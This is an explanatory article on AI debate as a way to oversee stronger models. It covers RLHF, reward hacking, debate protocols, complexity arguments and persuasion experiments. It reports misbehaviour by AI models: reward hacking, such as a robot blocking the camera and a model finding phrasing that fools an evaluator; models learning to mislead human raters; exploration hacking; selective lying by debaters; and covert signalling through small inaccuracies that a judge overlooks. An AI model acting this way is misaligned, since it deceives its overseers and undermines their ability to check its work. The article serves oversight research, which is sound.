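# AI debate and collaborative disagreement resolution as ways to oversee stronger models

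## What problem is debate between AI models meant to solve?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI models, called debaters, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which is correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed this as a way to train models, with a debater earning reward when the judge sides with it. The proposal responds to a weakness in how developers already train language models, which relies on people recognising a good answer when they see one.

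### Training from human feedback

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed that software could learn Atari games and simulated robot movement from people's choices between pairs of short clips of its behaviour. With a language model, written answers take the place of the clips. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to many such choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ on prompt x:

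P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

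Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time rates it as correct, and whether the reward model predicts a good rating. Training directly raises the score the reward model gives, and improves correctness only as far as that score tracks it. Where the score doesn't track correctness, a model can raise its reward by exploiting the score's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

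In an early case, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand in front of the camera so that it looked to the evaluator as if it had succeeded. The researchers stopped this by adding visual cues to the scene, which they could do because they could see what had gone wrong.

Text offers fewer such cues. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model earned reward when an evaluator model answered "Yes" to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first. Much later in training, it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had found wording that got a "Yes" for wrong solutions, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Mixing in a small share of prompts with known answers prevented the collapse, but a supervisor doesn't have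 known answers for the hardest questions.

Evidence that ordinary RLHF does the same to human evaluators is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check a model's answers to questions about a long story. In one setting, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% before training to 70.2% after it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* According to their longer write-up on the forum LessWrong, the training runs cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482, and the reward model never saw the story at all, so neither network could tell a true answer from an invented one. When they re-ran one setting with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they did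 not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that real evaluators also lack the time to check long sources. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the size of the effect in normal training is still unknown.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a theorem that if evaluators' mistakes follow a pattern a model can learn, a robustly capable model is certain to generalise in an undesirable way. An evaluator's habit of trusting confident prose is one such pattern, while random slips are mostly noise.

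### Scalable oversight

Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the model to imitate. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body, and RLHF covers these. On still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation. A second model could point out flaws in the answer, but its objections might be wrong too. Something then has to check the objections, and then the checks, and debate is the limit of this sequence.

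Scalable oversight covers methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask that such supervision, whether labels, rewards or critiques, stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets the more demanding aim that every answer people rely on should trace back to a setting where a human fully understood why it was correct.

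### How the debate game works

The simplest version has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

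Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with each statement, and the debate ends when one side gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

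The exchange follows a single line of argument, the one the debaters themselves consider decisive, so it is short enough for a person to read. It leaves out beaches, prices and the weather in February. Following one line also makes the rules stricter than those of ordinary conversation. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was evidently a good enough reply to her first answer.

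Both debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, as in the training of Go programs, which keeps them evenly matched. In the original design, each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Because human time is expensive, a separate model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the model can answer without a debate, and the hope is that training has made honesty a habit by rewarding it. All of this depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the theoretical argument for that claim draws on complexity theory.

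### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 could not sustain an argument, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to guess a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had six, or four in a harder version. The winner was the debater whose digit the classifier then rated more likely.

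OpenAI's plain-language account, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a debate game about a handwritten 5. The dishonest debater claims the digit is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which both digits share. The honest debater responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

| Pixels the judge sees | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar must name its digit first |
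|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The usually quoted rises, from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four, overstate the effect of pixel choice alone. With random pixels the classifier picks among ten digits, while in the last column it chooses only between the two that the debaters have named. In the middle column, all ten digits stay open and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. The gain over random pixels there is 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Irving and colleagues regard the version with named digits as closer to a real debate, which is reasonable, since committing to a claim is part of the game. They also helped the liar by letting it try all nine false digits on each image and win if any one of them succeeded.

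The experiment shows that a weak judge can learn more from evidence selected by two opponents than from evidence selected at random, even though one of them is trying to deceive it. It is much less clear how far this applies to arguments in language. A debater can choose a misleading pixel, but any pixel it reveals is guaranteed to be in the image, whereas a sentence may be false. The judge was a classifier, which has no prior opinions and is not swayed by eloquence. The debaters were untrained search programs that had full access to the judge and tried out 10,000 continuations before each move. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest side could not point to a black gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

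In a second game, which was closer to a debate in ordinary language, two people used a prototype website to argue over whether a picture that the judge could not see showed a cat or a dog. They could say anything, true or false, and each could reveal one genuine pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, calls it a blade of grass, and Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the facts around it, and eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. OpenAI said that the honest player tended to win, but these were informal games among its own staff and it published no figures.

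### Testing a method when somebody has to know the answer

Debate is meant for questions that the supervisor cannot answer, but an experimenter needs the answers to test whether debate works. The common way around this is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less reliable than experts. The non-experts try to get good results from the model without expert help, and experts then grade the results. Cotra's example is whether a group with no clinicians and no access to the medical literature could get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The model has been trained on a great deal of medical research, but also on plenty of outdated research and uninformed posts.

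Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people could chat freely with an unreliable assistant. These conversations greatly improved participants' scores but left them well below experts. On specialised exam questions, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, compared with 65.6% for the model alone with the best prompting and a published estimate of 90% for experts. On questions about long stories, with a five-minute limit, participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, compared with 66.9% for the model alone and 93.5% for experts. Some conditions were generous. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could do, and the researchers excluded two of the ten participants because they outperformed the model unaided. Participants also sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident.

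*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) later applied the design beyond quizzes, to people who request software in plain language and cannot check the resulting code.

### What debate has to beat

The accuracy of judges who have read a debate means little without a baseline. The most basic baseline is the accuracy of unaided judges, who answer with no help from stronger models. If judges who read the debate do no better, the debaters have not helped them.

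In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this condition with people as consultants, and the dishonest ones deceived their judges 40% of the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They intend this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and they concede that it makes consultancy easy to outperform.

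In ordinary consultancy, the model is assigned the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues also examine "open" consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it would have chosen. On their text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was correct 84% of the time, so the same judge would score 84%. Whether debate beats consultancy therefore depends a good deal on which kind of consultancy it is compared with.

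Even if debate does better in a fair comparison, the cause is uncertain, because debate adds both a second opinion and an exchange between the two models. Double consultancy keeps the second opinion but removes the exchange. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models argue at length without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge then sees both sets in random order. Any advantage that debate has over double consultancy must come from the exchange.

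The judge can be weaker than the debaters in two ways. Under information asymmetry, the debaters can read material that the judge cannot. They might have a 5,000-word story, while the judge sees only a question about why a character missed a party, two possible answers, and whatever passages the debaters quote. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, software confirms that each quotation appears in the text. Under capability asymmetry, the judge sees everything the debaters see but knows less or reasons less well. On a graduate-level chemistry question, a judge without the training can read both arguments in full and still not know which reaction step is impossible.

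When experimenters hide a text from the judge, they know exactly what the judge is missing and can measure the upper limit of the judge's performance by handing the text over. But a verified quotation, much like a pixel in the digit game, is a fragment that cannot be false, and a chemistry argument contains no such fragments. Jiang and colleagues consider information asymmetry a poor proxy for a gap in capability, and later results with judges differ between experiments where the judge lacks information and those where the judge is less capable.

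Capability gaps are harder to establish. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use benchmark rankings to choose debaters stronger than the model judges, and they recruit human judges who are not experts on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They also ask each judge for an answer before the debate, because a judge who was already right does not show that the debate helped.

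## Why might honesty be the winning strategy in a debate?

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Experiments have to settle whether this is true for each task. If it is, Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy, and that both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

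The rules favour whoever is attacking a lie. In competitive debate between people, a speaker loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's points unanswered. In AI debate, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, so a liar has to defend every part of the story. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

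### Narrowing a claim until the judge can check it

Most claims rest on smaller claims, so the full case for an answer forms a tree, and a debate follows one branch down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library of ready-made code. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can settle that by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code.

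A liar cannot steer the debate towards true sub-claims, because the opponent chooses which sub-claim to examine. Irving and colleagues show this with prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count all the primes.

1. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She says four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob points to the upper half.
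2. She says one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to 12 to 15.
3. She says one in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob points to 14 and 15.
4. She has to name one of them, and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

She could have put the false count elsewhere, but she couldn't have avoided one, because her figures have to add up to seven. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers up to a trillion takes only about 40 rounds.

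### The comparison with complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. To apply it to debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program, H, that takes a statement and outputs true or false. "Fast" means that H runs in polynomial time, so doubling the length of the question multiplies the running time by at most some fixed number, such as four or eight. In the formulas below, ∃x means "there is some x" and ∀y means "for every y".

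| What the judge reads | Formula | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | H(q) | P | Imitating human answers |
| The question and a proposed answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning from human ratings |
| The question, an answer and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A two-round game |
| The question and many alternating turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Debate |

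P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone. NP contains those whose answers the judge can check, as anyone can check a completed sudoku. In the next row, Alice wins if she can find an answer that the judge still accepts after every possible reply from Bob. Each extra turn lets the game cover harder problems. With a polynomial number of turns, it covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding who wins a game of Go from a given position when the number of moves is limited. A beginner cannot tell who should win, but two experts can play the game out and the beginner can count the score.

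A judge can decide such a debate correctly by reading only a small part of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a question correctly. In its cross-examination method, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or gives the location of one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs. For a computation of s elementary steps, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The same logarithmic growth holds for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, and it is the slowest growth possible for a question whose answer depends on every bit of its input.

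Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. The theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. When the judge reads only 23 bits, the verdict depends entirely on one check, so an error in that check decides the debate.

### What the argument assumes

Debate needs evenly matched debaters, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. To match them, Irving and colleagues suggest self-play, as well as letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. This access would make an intentional lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. Turn order can still give one side an advantage. In their digit experiment with six pixels and a liar free to change its claim, the honest side won 81.5% of games when the liar moved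 first and 67.4% when the honest side moved first.

For honesty to win, the judge has to decide the last step of the debate correctly. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so if Alice opens with a popular falsehood, the judge may reject a premise of Bob's refutation that both debaters accept. The last step may also be unfamiliar, even if it is small. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to one inference in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The judge can check whether the conclusion follows from statements the debaters agree on, but Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. They also point out that many judgements weigh several lines of evidence together, while a debate examines only one. They expect that above some level of judging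 skill, only the debaters' ability limits the method, but they leave open whether people reach that level.

Training also has to find the equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer encounter any. One model then starts lying again and wins. Practising against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this. Real training will only get close to the equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues say the case for honest behaviour near it is "far from a solid argument".

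### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and, when the debaters disagree, the judge picks the true one with probability q. A debater who argues for the true answer then wins with probability q, and one who argues for the false answer wins with probability 1 − q. The difference is 2q − 1, so honesty is the better strategy only when q exceeds one half. At q = 0.7, for example, honesty wins 70% of debates and lying wins 30%. At q = 0.5, training favours neither strategy, and below that it rewards lying.

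The debaters may also choose the same answer. Suppose each wins half the time when they do. At q = 0.7, a debater facing an honest opponent wins 50% of the time by being honest and 30% by lying. Against a liar, it wins 70% of the time by being honest and 50% by telling the same lie. Honesty is better by 20 percentage points in both cases, which is half the margin in the simple comparison, and the break-even point is the same.

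Eloquence that both sides can use should roughly cancel out, but only a liar can use some devices, such as an invented statistic or a neat story where the truth is messy. Suppose such a device is available on a fraction f of questions and cuts the honest side's chance of winning from 70% to 20%. The honest side's average chance of winning, q, is then 0.7 − 0.5f, which reaches one half when f is 40%. If f is 60%, q is 0.4 and the margin is −0.2, so training would teach the models to lie.

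Lying can win more debates than honesty well before that point, because a debater can choose whether to lie on each question. If f is 20%, the average q is 0.6, and a debater who is always honest wins 60% of debates against an opponent on the other side. A debater who lies only when the device is available wins 72%. Judges who are right most of the time can therefore still reward selective dishonesty. Such devices may not be rare. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases.

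In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) generalize the margin into the agent score difference, which is the score a model earns under a protocol by arguing for the truth minus the score for arguing for a falsehood. If a win scores one and a loss scores zero, the difference equals 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the truthful side wins. They prefer this measure to judge accuracy because a protocol is meant to reward truth-telling more than deception, and because experiments designed around debate do not carry over well to other protocols.

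Judge accuracy and the agent score difference can diverge widely. In open consultancy, a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 84% of the time on the text-only tasks of Kenton and colleagues, but the agent score difference would be zero because the consultant would earn as much for a wrong answer. The measures can also diverge when a debater's reward is the probability that the judge gives to its answer. A judge who always gives the correct answer a probability of 55% is right every time, but the score difference is only 0.1. If the judge instead gives it 95% in four debates out of five and 5% in the fifth, accuracy falls to 80% but the difference rises to 0.54.

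### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a more basic difficulty that had arisen in experiments with debate, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into sub-claims so hard that an honest opponent cannot tell which is false.

Suppose Alice claims that N, a number with thousands of digits, is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of N, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, which would make N prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that N is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and neither debater can find them. Bob therefore knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false, but he has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which.

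Making the debaters equally capable does not help, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning her will not expose it. Changing the judge's rule does not help much. If Bob has to locate the flaw, Alice's false argument nearly always wins. If he only has to say that a flaw exists, he can say so even when the number really is prime, and correct arguments lose too. The original theory avoids these problems only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let Bob find the factor.

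### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this by restricting what counts as an argument. Alice has to write out her whole case in steps that a person could judge one at a time, and Bob looks for a bad step. The protocol is doubly efficient because it keeps the work manageable for both the judge and the honest debater, who needs only a polynomial number of steps even against a liar who uses exponentially many. Alice's list of ranges would not qualify, since no judge could check even one of the ranges.

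The protocol also handles randomness, which the 2018 design could not. When each step of a process is partly random, a dishonest Alice can choose outcomes that look plausible one by one but lead to a result that would almost never happen. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a remedy in which Alice states, at each step, the probability that the next bit of the computation is a 1. Each debater then contributes a random number, and the two numbers together determine the bit, so neither debater can choose it. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then samples the disputed step many times, using repeated human judgements if the step requires one, and compares the average with Alice's probability.

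This works only if the conclusion does not magnify small differences in human judgement. Formally, a shift in the probabilities of those judgements must change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The method scales because the number of samples depends on K, not on the length of the argument. But even with K = 1, the protocol's constants require more than 19 million samples, so nobody could run it on people as written.

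Writing everything down also takes a lot of work. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice, because it gives up the ability to focus on a small part of a much larger argument.

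### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate returns to sub-claims but changes what each side has to do.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that sub-claim in the same way, until it reaches something a person can judge.

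If neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins. He now only has to give probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, instead of finding her error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can produce such probabilities with not much more computation than she uses. In the example of N, he could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with there being one factor somewhere. Alice doesn't know which range contains it, so she can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong.

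Unfortunately, she would lose with the same argument if N really were prime. Bob's 99.9% would then be too low for every range, but by too little for her to prove it. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims cannot change the conclusion much. This requirement excludes a chain of 1,000 claims that all have to be true, which is as unstable as an argument can be.

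Alice needs only one stable argument, and one exists for prime numbers. It relies on a test that uses a randomly chosen starting number. Every prime passes for all starting numbers, and every other odd number fails for at least three quarters of them. If Alice claims that N passed 1,000 such tests, a few dozen mistakes would not affect the conclusion. For other questions, a correct argument may have no stable version, and the protocol then rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety and think people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

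The guarantees are limited. An honest prover with a stable argument wins against any estimator, but an honest estimator beats a dishonest prover only on average over many questions. The estimator's winning strategy is also tailored to one particular prover, and the proof builds it by repeatedly playing that prover against itself. The paper's first version contained an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrects by changing the definition of stability.

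There is little evidence yet that training finds the honest equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a very small model, with a billion parameters, to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that small scale alone does not explain it. Their experiment cannot really separate the two explanations, because they updated the prover at most 20 times and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability in the untrained baseline runs.

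### Letting the opponent object to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules and stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, Alice loses at once. He can instead choose one sub-claim to contest.

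In the paper's example, Alice defends a statistical assumption. The debaters agree to accept it if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most half of the papers can support it, so she is lying about at least one sixth of them. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she cited, and his chance of hitting a lie is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four. If she had instead claimed that 50 papers out of 99 supported her, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can win by pointing out that her claim depends on such a narrow majority.

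Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the example with two thirds. Each time Bob chooses a sub-claim, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false one. If the debate goes down d levels, his chance of choosing a false one at every level is at least 1 in ρᵈ. With five levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would be enough to catch Alice with 99% probability. This is a lot of human judgements for one question, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion sub-claims at the bottom of a tree that splits into 99 at each level.

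Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, so it rules out a debater who lies only where lying works, provided that the final human judgement is right. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of answers with no known structure, so further progress would need assumptions about how people judge.

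### Errors that judges make consistently

Systematic human errors can work against debate. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, models the human judge as a probability distribution over answers to each question. If a judge is right 70% of the time on a given question and the errors are random, asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer will recover the right one. But if the judge's most likely answer is wrong, asking more times makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

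Debate can magnify such errors, because a dishonest debater has some control over where the argument ends up. Suppose people are consistently wrong about 2% of the small questions at the bottom of the tree. If the debater could steer the argument to any of 100 of these questions, and the errors were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the questions would fool the judge.

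Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues argue that what matters is how judges perform on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards, not on typical ones. A similar problem already occurs in practice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that models trained against a language-model judge learn to fool it, and that adding an opponent reduces this.

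A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right majority verdict 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 80%. Model judges seem much closer to making the same errors than independent ones. *SLMJury* (2026) compared language models as judges of whether answers are correct. Its best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and its best jury of three 89.61%. Three judges as accurate as the best one, with independent errors, would have reached about 97%.

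Carro and colleagues tested juries on debates and found the same weakness. When the judges were copies of one model and the researchers had induced the same false belief in most of them, majority voting preserved the error, and seven judges did no better than three. Discussion among the judges improved accuracy only in mixed panels. The judges in those panels had different underlying models and different assigned personas, so the experiment does not show which kind of diversity helped. It also did not test the worst case, because the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for the judges' weak points.

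### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025), in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument depends on four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
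- Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during use, because training continues.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theory of debate bears mainly on the second claim. The fourth is needed because the theory supports only the conclusion that a model will be "mostly honest". In research, an occasional wrong result is often tolerable because later work corrects it. We would need a different argument for an agent whose single mistake could be catastrophic.

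The first claim depends on training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) seeks what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a process with enough good human data, training time and network capacity will produce a system with a stated property. It wants separate evidence that real training converges to that result. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training to keep training from rewarding it. A debater that never tried exposing its opponent's lies would never learn that doing so wins. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that showing convergence requires preventing exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues' case also depends on guarantees about exploration, and they present it as a sketch, with open research problems where evidence is missing.

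Even if debate produces honest answers, that may not be enough for safety. Holland and colleagues point out that many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among true statements for some purpose of its own. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge overlooks small inaccuracies in Alice's probabilities, and Alice can use them to convey information about an unrelated matter. Each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. Holland and colleagues propose checking for discrepancies that persist across several rounds. This gives the judge more work, and it limits the strategy they studied without ruling out others.

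## Can a debater win by being persuasive and wrong?

Debaters on either side can win over a judge with a confident tone, technical vocabulary or long arguments. This is a problem for debate if these tactics help the false side more than the true one, or if they sway judges so much that the evidence hardly matters. An experiment that finds rhetoric sways judges has not yet shown that lying helps a debater win.

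### Making debaters better at winning

In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that debate helped judges when people argued, but not when language models did. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, published in early 2024, in which Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same kind of task and set out to make the models more persuasive.

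Their debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, but the judge could not. The judge had to choose between the correct answer to a question about the story and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote simultaneously over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. They could show the judge quotations that software had verified against the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

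To strengthen a debater, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument, sometimes 16 or more. Another model, which like the judge had not read the story, then picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This is called best-of-N sampling. In a variant, a model wrote several critiques of a draft, and the debater revised the draft using the most helpful one. Neither technique retrains the debater or requires knowing the right answers.

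Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters swapped sides and argued again. From a tournament among 20 debaters, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players:

P(debater 1 beats debater 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

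E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings. A debater with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

The researchers used the correct answers only after this step, to rate each debater separately for defending true and false ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended correct answers, and the gap was wider among those with higher overall ratings. On a new set of questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With the strongest debaters, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without help, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%, although the 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

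In consultancy, the same techniques made judges less accurate. Selecting the most convincing of many drafts improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, which left more room to improve arguments for wrong ones, including through deception. Persuasive skill therefore helped judges when an equally skilled opponent had read the same story, but misled them when there was no opponent.

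### How much of the persuasion was evidence

Quotations decided many of these debates. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey relied mostly on quotes. The researchers also tested debates with only quotations or only arguments. A model judge did best with quotations alone, less well with both, and worst with arguments alone, so the debaters' arguments seem to have helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. They warn that without verified quotations, a debater could make up an alternative story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

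People picked the wrong answer in 12% of debates. The researchers who read through these cases mostly blamed the honest debater. It chose poor quotations in 67% of them and failed to respond properly to its opponent in 26%, though a wrong verdict could have several causes. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the honest debater never quoted it.

Some features of the experiment favoured honesty. Model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers capped the length. Developers had also trained the debaters to be honest, so the debaters tended to concede when assigned a wrong answer, though careful prompting reduced this. Part of the truth's advantage may therefore come from the models' training rather than from the debate.

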